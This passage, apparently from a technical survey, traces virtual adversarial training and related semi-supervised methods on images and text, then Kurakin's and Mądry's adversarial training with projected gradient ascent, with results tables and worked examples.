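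Miyato and colleagues then added entropy minimisation, an extra loss term that is lower when the network's predictions are more confident. Entropy measures how spread out a list of probabilities is. It is 0.69 for an even split between "cat" and "dog" and 0.33 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A network that gives every class the same probability around an unlabelled image has a virtual adversarial loss of zero there, even though its prediction is useless. Entropy minimisation penalises such predictions, so the two terms complement each other. The combination had an error of 13.15%.

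Simple data augmentation, with random shifts of up to two pixels and horizontal flips, reduced the error further, from 14.18% to 11.36% for virtual adversarial training and from 13.15% to 10.55% for the version with entropy minimisation. Augmentation therefore contributed something that the perturbations did not. The lowest earlier error that Miyato and colleagues list was 11.29%, from a method with much heavier augmentation.

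### Two ablations

An ablation changes or removes one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. One ablation varied K, the number of power iterations, for the large network without augmentation. More iterations did not reduce the error, which was 14.18% with one, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. These differences are smaller than the standard deviations, which ranged from 0.16 to 0.38 points.

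This supports K = 1 as a practical choice, but it does not prove that one iteration finds the worst perturbation in the ball. At the large radii that worked best on CIFAR-10, that perturbation may lie in a different direction from the top eigenvector, in which case no number of power iterations would find it.

The other ablation is the MNIST test described in the previous section, in which random noise still performed worse than virtual adversarial training when Miyato and colleagues averaged nine perturbations at every update. The averaging took ten backpropagations per step, compared with three for virtual adversarial training.

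### The robustness test of 2017

Miyato and colleagues also tested whether the method makes a network harder to fool. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 with virtual adversarial training and one without, then used each network to make a virtual adversarial example of each picture. Both networks classified both sets of examples over a range of perturbation radii.

At a radius of about 0.1 a person could not see the perturbation, and at about 1 the picture was only just recognisable. Up to a radius of about 1, the network trained with virtual adversarial training made far fewer mistakes than the ordinary network, even on examples made from the ordinary network. At larger radii it changed its answer more often than the ordinary network did. Miyato and colleagues consider this desirable, since a classifier should not keep the label "ship" for a picture that no longer looks like one.

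The attack was weak, however, because the perturbations came from the same approximation that the network had trained against. A determined attacker would try both signs of the perturbation, take several gradient steps and aim for a wrong label. The experiment therefore does not measure robustness to projected gradient ascent.

### The re-evaluation of 2018

By 2018, published scores for semi-supervised learning were hard to compare because research groups used different networks, training schedules and amounts of tuning. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), Oliver, Odena and colleagues rebuilt the leading methods in one codebase. They used a Wide ResNet (a standard image classifier) with about 1.5 million parameters, and gave every method, including training on labeled images alone, 1,000 automatic tuning trials.

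On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, training on the labelled images alone gave an error of 20.26%. The Π-model, which trains for equal predictions under two random alterations of an image, had an error of 16.37%. Mean Teacher, which takes its targets from a running average of the network's past parameters, had 15.87%. Virtual adversarial training had 13.86%, and adding entropy minimisation lowered this to 13.13%, the best result in the comparison. On SVHN with 1,000 labels, virtual adversarial training and Mean Teacher were nearly equal, at 5.63% and 5.65%, and the error of virtual adversarial training there stayed unusually steady as the number of labels fell.

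The same study gave reasons to doubt how much the unlabelled images helped. An earlier paper had reported that the Π-model cut the error from 34.85% to 12.36%, more than 22 points, but Oliver and colleagues found a gain of about four points over a well-tuned baseline. They also trained a larger, heavily regularised network on the 4,000 labelled images alone and got 13.4%, close to the best semi-supervised score on the smaller network. Pre-training the Wide ResNet on ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, and then fine-tuning it on the 4,000 images gave 12.09%, or 12.91% after they removed 252 ImageNet classes that resembled those in CIFAR-10. Pre-training only helps when a related labelled dataset exists, and they could not get it to work for SVHN.

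In another experiment, Oliver and colleagues trained a classifier for six kinds of animal and drew the unlabelled images from four classes, some of which were not among the six. When enough of the four classes were mismatched, the methods did worse than training on labels alone, though they had not re-tuned the settings for this case. Virtual adversarial training does worse here because the virtual label of a lorry image is a list of probabilities over animals, and the loss trains the network to keep predicting them.

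Oliver and colleagues also calculated that measuring error to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 validation images. That is five times the number of labelled training images in this test, and the gain from entropy minimisation was only 0.7 points. Small differences between methods therefore deserve little weight, but larger differences appeared the following year.

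### From the worst noise to realistic distortions

Suzuki and Sato (2020) explained in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning* that the norm ball limits the method. The loss smooths predictions only within ε of each training image, so it does not link the predictions for two cat images more than 2ε apart. Increasing ε does not fix this, because the ball then reaches into other classes. In their version of the 2018 set-up, with entropy minimisation, a radius of 6 gave an error of 13.68% and a radius of 10 gave 14.31%. Increasing the radius gradually to 10 during training gave 13.26%.

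Suzuki and Sato therefore used power iteration to search for the worst affine transformation of an image (a mixture of shifting, scaling, rotating and shearing) together with the worst additive noise. This lowered the error on CIFAR-10 to 11.70%, and to 11.26% with a growing radius. The same alterations with random parameters gave 12.71%, which was also better than virtual adversarial training, so changing the kind of alteration and searching for the worst one each lowered the error by about one percentage point. The search mattered more on SVHN, where random alterations gave 6.06%, worse than the 5.32% of virtual adversarial training, while the worst-case ones gave 3.10%.

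The methods that overtook virtual adversarial training dropped the search for an adversarial perturbation. *MixMatch* (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) averaged a network's predictions over two randomly flipped and cropped copies of each unlabelled image, then sharpened the average by raising its largest probabilities further. The network then trained on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. With 4,000 labels, MixMatch had an error of 6.24%, compared with 11.05% for virtual adversarial training re-tuned in the same codebase. With 250 labels, MixMatch had an error of 11.08%, compared with 36.03% for virtual adversarial training, the best of the older methods.

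UDA (unsupervised data augmentation) stays closer to Miyato's objective. In *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2019) also held the network's prediction on the clean image fixed and trained the network to match it on an altered image. They altered images with RandAugment, which picks operations at random from a list of 15, such as rotation, shearing and changes of colour or contrast. UDA had an error of 4.32% with 4,000 labels and 5.43% with 250, compared with 5.36% for the same network trained on all 50,000 labels with only flips and crops.

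Xie and colleagues attribute UDA's lower error to the quality of its noise. Virtual adversarial perturbations often contain fine-grained patterns that no real photograph has, while augmentation produces varied and realistic pictures. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the noise, because UDA also sharpens its targets and skips images on which the network is unsure. Their ablation is better evidence. With only flips and crops, UDA had an error of 10.94%, almost the same as virtual adversarial training. Blanking out a square patch of the image gave 5.43%, and RandAugment gave 4.32%.

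They also offered a theoretical argument for varied distortions. Suppose two images are linked whenever augmentation can turn one into the other, and augmentation never changes the true label. One labelled image then determines the label of every image connected to it through a chain of links. If the images fall into k equally likely groups with no links between them, the chance that a new image belongs to a group without any of the m labelled images is (1 − 1/k)^m. With 4,000 labels, this chance is about 37% for 4,000 groups and 1.8% for 1,000 groups. Stronger augmentation reduces the number of groups by merging them. A norm ball contains only close neighbours of each image, so it probably leaves many more groups separate.

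*FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) simplified the recipe. It had the network predict a label for a slightly shifted or flipped image, kept the label only if its probability was at least 0.95, and then trained the network to give that label to a heavily distorted copy of the image. The error was 4.26% with 4,000 labels and 5.07% with 250. With only four labelled images per class, it was 11% to 14%, depending on the type of distortion. With 4,000 labels in the same codebase, UDA's error was 4.88% and MixMatch's was 6.42%. Sohn and colleagues no longer ran virtual adversarial training as a baseline.

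| Method (CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels, Wide ResNet) | Test error | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 20.26% | Oliver and colleagues |
| Virtual adversarial training | 13.86% | Oliver and colleagues |
| The same with entropy minimisation | 13.13% | Oliver and colleagues |
| Virtual adversarial training, re-tuned | 11.05% | Berthelot and colleagues |
| MixMatch | 6.24% | Berthelot and colleagues |
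| UDA | 4.32% | Xie and colleagues |
| FixMatch | 4.26% | Sohn and colleagues |

The results in these rows come from different training procedures, and re-tuning alone changed the result for virtual adversarial training by almost three points. The gap between the re-tuned result and those of UDA and FixMatch is more than twice as large.

### Where the method stands now

According to *DoubleMatch* (2022), newer methods that combine consistent predictions with pseudo-labels (the network's own confident answers, used as training labels) had dominated semi-supervised image classification in the preceding years, and strong augmentation was crucial to their gains. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (2024) groups virtual adversarial training with UDA, though the former also requires a gradient step on the input.

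There is now little reason to use virtual adversarial training on its own for photographs. But UDA and FixMatch work because people know that tilting or recolouring a photograph of a cat doesn't change what it shows, and RandAugment's list of operations encodes that knowledge only for photographs. Virtual adversarial training needs no such list, just a model with usable gradients and a radius. Sohn and colleagues suggest replacing strong augmentation in FixMatch with adversarial perturbations because they don't depend on the type of data. The 2026 work on radio signals applies Miyato's approximation to one such other type.

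## The move to text, 2016: perturbing word embeddings

Virtual adversarial training needs an input that can change by small amounts, but words are discrete. The simplest numerical encoding of a word is a one-hot vector, which has an entry for every word in the vocabulary, with 1 for the word itself and 0 everywhere else. Replacing one word with another always changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so "good" is the same L2 distance, √2 (about 1.41), from "bad", "great" and "umbrella". A norm ball around a word with a radius below √2 therefore contains no other word, and a larger one contains the whole vocabulary.

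In 2016, Miyato and colleagues avoided the problem by perturbing the embeddings, which left the rest of the method almost as it was for images.

### One perturbation for the whole text

Let s be a text's word embeddings, joined end to end. Film reviews in the IMDB collection average 239 words, so with 256 numbers per embedding, s has about 61,000 numbers for an average review. The perturbation δ has as many numbers as s, and ε limits the L2 norm of δ as a whole.

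When the true label y is available, the perturbation is Goodfellow's single gradient step in the L2 ball:

δ = ε·g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of −log p(y | s, θ̂) with respect to s

The label-free version is the single round of power iteration from the image papers, starting from a small random vector d:

δ = ε·g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient of KL( p(· | s, θ̂), p(· | s + d, θ̂) ) with respect to d

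Because ε sets the length of the perturbation for the whole text, each word's embedding moves in proportion to the length of its gradient. If the gradients for a three-word text have lengths 3, 4 and 0, then ‖g‖ is 5, and with ε = 5 the first embedding moves by 3, the second by 4 and the third does not move.

### Why the embeddings need a fixed scale

Pixels have a fixed range, but embeddings are parameters that training can change. Suppose training multiplies all the embeddings by 10 and divides the weights applied to them by 10. The predictions stay the same, but a perturbation of length ε now has a tenth of its former effect on the logits and about a hundredth of its former effect on the divergence. Training could therefore lower the virtual adversarial loss without making the model any smoother with respect to the words. The method's independence from the parametrisation, described earlier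 for images, does not hold here because the perturbed quantity is itself a parameter.

Miyato and colleagues therefore replaced each embedding v with a normalised one:

v̄ = (v − mean) / standard deviation

"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" normalises each of the 256 embedding entries using its mean and standard deviation over the whole vocabulary, with each word weighted by its frequency in the training texts. On IMDB, ε = 5 worked very well for both adversarial and virtual adversarial training. After normalisation, a typical word embedding has a norm of about √256 = 16, and the concatenated embeddings of an average review have a norm of about 247, so a perturbation of norm 5 is roughly 2% of the size of the input.

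It's less clear how much normalisation matters in practice. On its own it did slightly worse than no normalisation, with an IMDB error of 7.39% against 7.33%. Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2019), in *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function*, left it out because accuracy fell in their first experiments, and they still got large gains from both losses. In principle, a model without normalisation can make the perturbations insignificant by learning very large embeddings, but their models evidently didn't do this enough to spoil the method.

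### The experiments

The classifier was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Miyato and colleagues first trained it as a language model, to predict the next word, on the labelled and unlabelled texts together. They then initialised the classifier with the language model's embeddings and weights. The baseline had therefore already learned from the unlabelled text, so any gain from the perturbations was in addition to the gain from this pretraining.

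The baseline was initialized from a pretrained language model and used embedding dropout but no perturbations. The researchers tuned the general hyperparameters on this baseline, then tuned only the perturbation size ε and the embedding dropout rate for each method. The table gives test errors.

| Dataset | Labelled | Unlabelled | Baseline | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
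| IMDB (film reviews) | 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec (reviews of electronics) | 24,792 | 197,025 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| RCV1 (news, 55 topics) | 15,564 | 668,640 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
| DBpedia (Wikipedia, 14 categories) | 560,000 | none | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | not reported |
| Rotten Tomatoes (review snippets) | 9,596 | 7,911,684 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |

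On IMDB, replacing the adversarial perturbation with random noise gave an error rate of 7.20% with labelled texts and 6.78% with both labelled and unlabelled texts. The baseline made roughly 1,850 mistakes on 25,000 test reviews. Noise on both kinds of text removed about 150 of them, adversarial training about 300 and virtual adversarial training about 370. The best earlier error rate was 5.94%, from a more complicated model that read the text in both directions.

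Most of the gain came from the perturbations, and the unlabelled text added a smaller part. An ablation by Sachan and colleagues separates the two more cleanly, using a bidirectional LSTM that is not pretrained as a language model. Its IMDB error was 6.43% with the ordinary loss, 5.96% with adversarial training, and 5.98% with the label-free loss on the same labelled reviews. With unlabelled reviews added, the error was 5.52% for the label-free loss, 4.47% for entropy minimisation, and 4.32% for all the losses combined. The unlabelled data included the text of the test reviews, so these last three figures may be slightly too low. Training took about 15 hours with the combined loss, compared with 15 minutes with the ordinary one.

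### The failure on Rotten Tomatoes

Rotten Tomatoes is the one dataset on which virtual adversarial training did worse than the baseline. Its snippets average 20 words, and the unlabelled texts, which Miyato and colleagues took from Amazon film reviews, outnumber the labelled ones by more than 800 to 1. They suspected that the virtual adversarial loss on the unlabelled texts overwhelmed the ordinary loss, so that training favoured stable predictions over correct ones. In slides for a talk on the paper, they added that this would spread wrong labels. Spreading labels helped with the clusters on a plane, but it also spreads mistakes when the labelled examples are too weak to correct them. Adding the labelled adversarial loss lowered the error to 16.6%, the lowest of the four methods.

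Sachan and colleagues found something similar on IMDB. The error fell as they added unlabelled reviews, levelled off at about 25,000 (the number of labelled reviews), and then rose sharply.

The failure did not recur when others repeated the experiment. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, reimplemented the method with the same source of unlabelled reviews and got 14.26% error with virtual adversarial training, against a baseline of 17.36%. The results may differ because they kept the version of each model that did best on held-out data, while Miyato and colleagues trained for a fixed number of steps. If the unlabelled loss comes to dominate late in training, stopping early would avoid the damage. The test sets were also small, at 1,066 snippets, so the original gap of 1.2 points is about 13 snippets per test set,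 averaged over five random splits.

### "Good" and "bad"

Miyato and colleagues also examined how the training changed the embeddings. A language model gives "good" and "bad" similar vectors because both words appear before the same nouns. In the baseline, "good" was the 4th nearest neighbour of "bad", and it stayed 4th after training with random noise. After adversarial or virtual adversarial training, it fell to 36th. Similarly, "bad" fell from 3rd nearest neighbour of "good" to 19th with adversarial training and 21st with virtual adversarial training.

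Their explanation is that a model can't keep words of opposite meaning close together if its prediction must stay the same under any small shift in the embeddings. But the perturbations may not be necessary to separate them. Sachan and colleagues started from embeddings in which "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", and ordinary training on the labels removed it from that list. With the combined loss, the neighbours became words that signal a favourable review, such as "well-acted" and "thought-provoking".

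### A regulariser and "no longer" a defence

On images, adversarial training was meant to improve accuracy and protect against attackers. For text, Miyato and colleagues kept only the goal of accuracy, writing that their training is "no longer intended as a defense against an adversary". Their reasons were that a perturbed embedding matches no word and that an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

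In the baseline, the cosine distance between "good" and "bad" (one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors) was 0.361. If both vectors have the typical length of 16, the two words are about 14 apart, nearly three times the perturbation radius of 5. Swapping even these neighbouring words would therefore move the input well outside the ball used in training. Miyato and colleagues reported no attacks with altered words, so their results are about clean accuracy.

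Sato and colleagues illustrated the mismatch with a sentence that wrongly used "practise" where "play" belonged. The original method pushed the embedding of "practise" in a direction whose closest match in the vocabulary was a misspelling of "unfortunately". They then restricted each word's perturbation to a weighted mix of directions towards its ten nearest neighbours, and this version pushed "practise" towards "play". The restriction did not reduce accuracy on IMDB, where the label-free version had an error of 5.66%, compared with 5.69% for unrestricted perturbations. It also helped them find real adversarial texts, including a negative review that the model classified as positive after "this" was changed to "that".

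Park, Kim and Kang (2021), in *Consistency Training with Virtual Adversarial Discrete Perturbation*, replaced words instead of perturbing their embeddings. The gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean text, so it can't rank candidate words. They therefore sharpened the target first, which turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into about 0.99 and 0.01. The sharpened target differs from the prediction, so the gradient is no longer zero. For a random quarter of the positions, a second language model proposed ten words that fit the context, and the method chose the one estimated from the gradient to increase the divergence most. With ten labelled news articles per topic, accuracy was 79.4% for ordinary training, 82.3% for embedding perturbations and 86.2% for word swaps. Picking at random among the ten proposals gave 83.8%, so the adversarial choice added 2.4 points. With 2,500 labels per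 topic, ordinary training, embedding perturbations and word swaps were within a point of each other.

Later papers haven't always repeated the disclaimer. Sato and colleagues did, but Goyal and colleagues list the 2016 method in a table of defences while describing it in the text as regularisation. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also classifies virtual adversarial training as regularisation, which it says usually needs less computation than adversarial training but can be less effective against targeted attacks.

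### Labelling every word

Researchers also applied the label-free loss to sequence labelling, in which the model labels each word instead of the whole text. Examples include named entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organisations) and chunking (dividing a sentence into phrases). *Robust Multilingual Part-of-Speech Tagging via Adversarial Training* (2017) had already used the labelled loss to tag words as nouns, verbs and so on in 27 languages, and found that it helped across them.

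The gains from unlabelled text were small at first. *Semi-Supervised Sequence Modeling with Cross-View Training* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2018) used virtual adversarial training as a baseline. The method was scored by F1, which combines the share of marked phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases found. It raised F1 from 91.2 to 91.8 for named entities and left it at 95.1 for chunking. Deleting random words from the input did better on all six labelling and parsing tasks.

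In *SeqVAT*, Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2020) blamed the output layer. Strong labelling models end in a conditional random field, which scores the whole sequence of labels, so it can learn, for example, that a song title often follows a singer's name. The usual virtual adversarial loss compares predictions word by word and does not capture these links. Comparing the probabilities of all possible label sequences directly is impractical, because ten words with nine possible labels each have about 3.5 billion labellings. Chen and colleagues kept the k most probable labellings of the clean sentence, with k = 3 for news text, and combined the probabilities of all the others into one extra entry. With k = 3, this gives a list of four probabilities, and the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed lists is easy to compute.

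| Method (F1 score) | Chunking | Named entities |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.18 | 91.20 |
| Word-by-word loss, labelled text only | 95.21 | 91.55 |
| SeqVAT, labelled text only | 95.45 | 91.76 |
| Word-by-word loss with unlabelled text | 96.12 | 91.70 |
| SeqVAT with unlabelled text | 96.34 | 92.27 |

The improvements are statistically significant but small. On chunking, unlabelled text contributed more than the switch from single words to sequences.

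### Spoken requests and choosing what to label

Voice assistants have to identify what a user wants (the intent) and which words carry the details, such as a date or a city (the slots). Senay, Youbi Idrissi and Haziza (2020), in *VirAAL*, trained one model for both tasks and computed a single perturbation from the average of the two tasks' gradients. Two separate perturbations would need extra passes through the network and could train the shared layers in conflicting directions. However, when the two gradients cancel out, the loss vanishes.

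Senay and colleagues combined virtual adversarial training with active learning, in which the model picks the examples for a person to label next. It picks those with the highest entropy, where it is least certain, so the choice depends on the quality of the model's probabilities. They expected smoother predictions to improve those probabilities. On SNIPS, a set of about 13,000 requests to a voice assistant, their model, trained only on intents, reached 96.43% accuracy with 2% of the labels, against 96.05% for ordinary training with all of them. Without virtual adversarial training, choosing by entropy was often worse than choosing at random.

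When one model learned both tasks, it did better with 10% of the labels than ordinary training did with all of them. Intent accuracy was 97.89% against 96.86%, and slot F1 was 88.95 against 87.40. Using entropy to choose which requests to label added little in this setting. Senay and colleagues suspect that the two uncertainty scores don't combine well, since the slot score is an average over all the words in a request and the intent score is a single number.

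## The minimax problem and projected gradient ascent, 2016–2017

Miyato's group used perturbations in training to lower the error on ordinary images and texts. During the same years, other researchers treated perturbations as attacks that a network must withstand, and looked for stronger ones. In 2017 this work produced a training method that is still the basis for most robust image classifiers.

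### Adversarial training on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied adversarial training to ImageNet, whose photographs are far larger and more varied than MNIST digits. They trained Inception v3, a standard classifier of the period, and replaced half of the 32 images in each batch with perturbed versions. They drew a random radius of at most 16, on the 0–255 pixel scale, for each perturbed image because a network trained at one fixed radius resisted only perturbations of that size.

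To make the perturbations, they took a single sign step like Goodfellow's, but aimed it towards the label that the network considered least likely. For testing they also used an iterative attack, which starts at δ = 0 and repeats

δ ← clip( δ + α·sign(g) )

where g is the gradient of the loss against the true label at the current point x + δ, and clipping keeps every entry of δ between −ε and ε. With a step size α of 1, the attack takes ten steps for ε = 8 and twenty for ε = 16. A variant steps towards the least likely label instead, and it can fool an ordinary network more than 99% of the time.

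| Attack (ImageNet, ε = 8) | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Ten steps away from the true label | 26.4% | 23.5% |
| Ten steps towards the least likely label | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Training on single-step adversarial examples almost eliminated the damage from single-step attacks but gave practically no protection against attacks that took ten smaller steps. Against the attack on the true label, the trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this lowered clean accuracy significantly without making the network robust. They suspected that much larger networks might be necessary. When they varied Inception v3 from half to twice its normal width, the wider adversarially trained networks kept a larger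 share of their clean accuracy under attack, with some exceptions for iterative attacks.

They found, however, that examples from iterative attacks transferred less often between networks. At ε = 16, 56% of the one-step examples that fooled one Inception v3 network also fooled a second, separately trained copy, compared with 13% for the iterative attack towards the least likely label. Iterating therefore helps an attacker a great deal when they can see the network's parameters, but less when they can't.

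### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with Goodfellow's original step, which uses the true label, the network's accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on images perturbed at ε = 8. They called this effect label leaking. A single step changes an image in a simple way that depends on its true label, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Goodfellow's MNIST classifier had also leaked labels, on 79 of 10,000 test digits at ε = 0.3, but the attack caused so many errors that nobody noticed.

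Choosing the perturbation without the true label prevents label leaking. With a step towards the least likely label, accuracy was higher on clean images (77.3%) than at ε = 8 (73.4%), as expected. Kurakin and colleagues recommend aiming away from the network's own most likely label, or using Miyato's divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions. The virtual label thus also prevents label leaking in both training and testing. The leak also disappears with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are harder to predict.

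### Training as a minimax problem

Two groups had already written adversarial training as a minimax problem in 2015. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, minimised the loss on the worst perturbation of each training image, whereas Goodfellow's group had mixed the losses on clean and perturbed images. They also proposed perturbing the output of a network's lower layers instead of the image, an idea close to the later perturbation of word embeddings. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, reached the same objective from robust optimisation, which looks for solutions that stay good when the data are slightly wrong. Both groups thought the inner maximisation was too hard to solve properly, so they replaced it with a single step based on a linear approximation.

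Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took the inner problem seriously. Their objective is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y, θ) ]

where L is the cross-entropy loss and E is the average over images x with their true labels y. Attacking a network means solving the inner maximisation, and training a robust one means solving the outer minimisation. Earlier attacks and defences become better or worse approximations of these two problems.

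A low value of the objective also implies a guarantee. If the largest loss in the ball around an image is below 0.69, the true label keeps a probability above one half for every allowed perturbation, so no attack within that radius can change the answer. Nobody can compute the largest loss exactly for a network of useful size. Any search gives only a lower bound on it, and a weak search makes a network look safer than it is. Shaham's group, for example, had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, measured with the one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

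### Projected gradient ascent

Mądry's group searched with projected gradient ascent (PGA). It draws a random δ inside the ball and then repeats

δ ← Π( δ + α·sign(g) )

where g is the gradient of the loss at x + δ and Π is the projection back into the ball. For the L∞ ball, this projection is Kurakin's clipping. Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, note that the random start is the only difference between the two methods.

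To see what the extra steps achieve, suppose the loss rises by δ₁ + 4δ₁δ₂ and both entries must stay between −1 and 1. The gradient is (1 + 4δ₂, 4δ₁), which is (1, 0) at the clean input. One full sign step therefore goes to (1, 0), where the loss has risen by 1. The linear approximation does not depend on δ₂, because changing δ₂ has no effect on the loss while δ₁ is zero.

PGA with steps of 0.5 takes a new gradient each time:

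| Step | Gradient before the step | New δ | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (1, 0.5) | 3 |
| 3 | (3, 4) | (1, 1), after projection from (1.5, 1) | 5 |

After the first step, δ₁ is no longer zero and the gradient is positive in δ₂, so raising δ₂ also increases the objective. The third step reaches the maximum over the whole box.

The result also depends on the starting point. If the search starts at (−0.5, −0.5), the gradient is (−1, −2), so the search moves to (−1, −1), where the loss increase is 3. The gradient there points out of the box, so the search stays. PGA finds local maxima, and the method itself does not ensure that they are nearly as high as the best one.

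### Evidence from many restarts

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point of projected gradient ascent matters for real networks. For several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran it from 100,000 random points in the perturbation ball around each image until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were close together, without outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and their directions from the image were nearly perpendicular to one another.

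They concluded that the ball contains many different maxima of similar height, so one run of PGA is usually about as good as another. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGA is robust to any attack that relies only on gradients. They acknowledged that a much higher maximum could still exist in some narrow region that gradients rarely lead to, but the experiment suggests that other gradient-based attackers would also have trouble finding it.

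### Danskin's theorem

Once the search has returned a perturbation, training has to change θ. Mądry's group computes the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to θ while treating δ as a constant, although the worst δ depends on θ. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies this. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of L(x + δ, y, θ) over the ball. If L is differentiable in θ with a continuous gradient, and a single δ* attains the maximum, then

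gradient of φ at θ = gradient of L(x + δ*, y, θ) with respect to θ, with δ* held fixed

For example, if θ is between −1 and 1, then θδ − ½δ² is largest over δ between −1 and 1 at δ* = θ. The maximum is φ(θ) = ½θ², with slope θ. Differentiating θδ − ½δ² with respect to θ at fixed δ gives δ, which also equals θ at the maximum. Huang's group had proved a similar result in 2015, also for an exact maximiser.

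The theorem also clarifies the effect of Miyato's decision to ignore how δ changes with θ. For a unique, exact maximiser, the ignored term contributes nothing to the gradient. The term remains in virtual adversarial training because one round of power iteration finds only an approximate maximiser.

Neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. ReLU units and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, put kinks in the loss, so its gradient is not continuous. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless because training practically never lands exactly on a kink. A more serious problem is that PGA returns a local maximum, which may not be the highest point in the ball. They reply that the theorem still applies to a smaller region where that local maximum is the highest point. Training then lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGA found, but the argument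 does not show that the loss falls elsewhere in the ball.

When several perturbations tie for the maximum loss, a small step against the gradient at one of them may not lower φ, although Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that it does at any maximiser. For example, the largest value of δθ for δ between −1 and 1 is |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. The gradient at δ = 1 is 1, so a step against it lowers θ, but |θ| rises in both directions from zero. Their restarts found many separate maxima of nearly equal height, so near-ties are probably common in practice, and a training step that lowers the loss at one maximum may raise it at another.

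The case for the method is therefore mainly empirical. In training runs, the loss on freshly computed adversarial examples fell steadily on both datasets.

### Network size and the results by attack

Kurakin's suspicion about network size was right, at least on small images. Separating the squares around the training points takes a more complicated boundary than separating the points themselves. Mądry's group started with an MNIST network that had 2 filters in its first layer and 4 in its second, and kept doubling it. The smallest networks learned to classify ordinary digits accurately, but when trained against PGA at ε = 0.3, they gave every image the same label. With more filters, training succeeded, and the worst-case loss fell as the network grew.

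On CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (2017) compared a standard residual network with one whose layers were ten times as wide. Training used seven steps of projected gradient ascent, each of size 2, with ε = 8.

| CIFAR-10 network and training | Clean | One step | 7 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Narrow, one-step adversarial | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
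| Narrow, PGA | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, one-step adversarial | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGA | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on single-step attacks show label leaking, meaning they are more accurate on one-step examples than on clean images. They fail completely against seven-step attacks, yet they would look the most robust in the table if tested only with the attack used in training. The wider network mainly recovered clean accuracy, reaching 87.3% compared with 79.4% for the narrower one, and gained about two points against 20-step attacks.

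For MNIST, the group trained a network with 32 and 64 filters on 40 steps of size 0.01, with ε = 0.3.

| Attack on the MNIST network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| One step | 95.6% |
| PGA, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGA, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGA, 40 steps from each of 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGA, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 89.3% |
| The same, computed on a separately trained copy | 95.7% |

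A network of the same design with ordinary training scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% after a one-step attack. Using more steps and more starts lowered the robust network's accuracy by almost four more points, so a single run of PGA is a good attack but misses some adversarial examples.

MNIST may have been an easy case. Mądry and colleagues found that the robust network used only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter compares each pixel with a threshold, so small changes to dark pixels have no effect on it. This works for digits that are nearly black and white, but not for photographs. Mądry and colleagues called the 45.8% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 "still far from satisfactory".

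The CIFAR-10 result has nevertheless held up well. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, tests every network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks that includes improved versions of PGA. Mądry's network scores 44.04%, less than two points below the 2017 figure, while a network with ordinary training scores 0.00%. This supports the conjecture that other gradient-based attacks would be little stronger than PGA.

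### From projected gradient ascent to power iteration

PGA and Miyato's power iteration look like different algorithms, but on the quadratic approximation of the virtual adversarial loss they are nearly the same. The gradient of ½δᵀHδ is Hδ. In an L2 ball, a PGA step that uses this gradient directly, without taking signs, gives

δ + αHδ = (I + αH)δ

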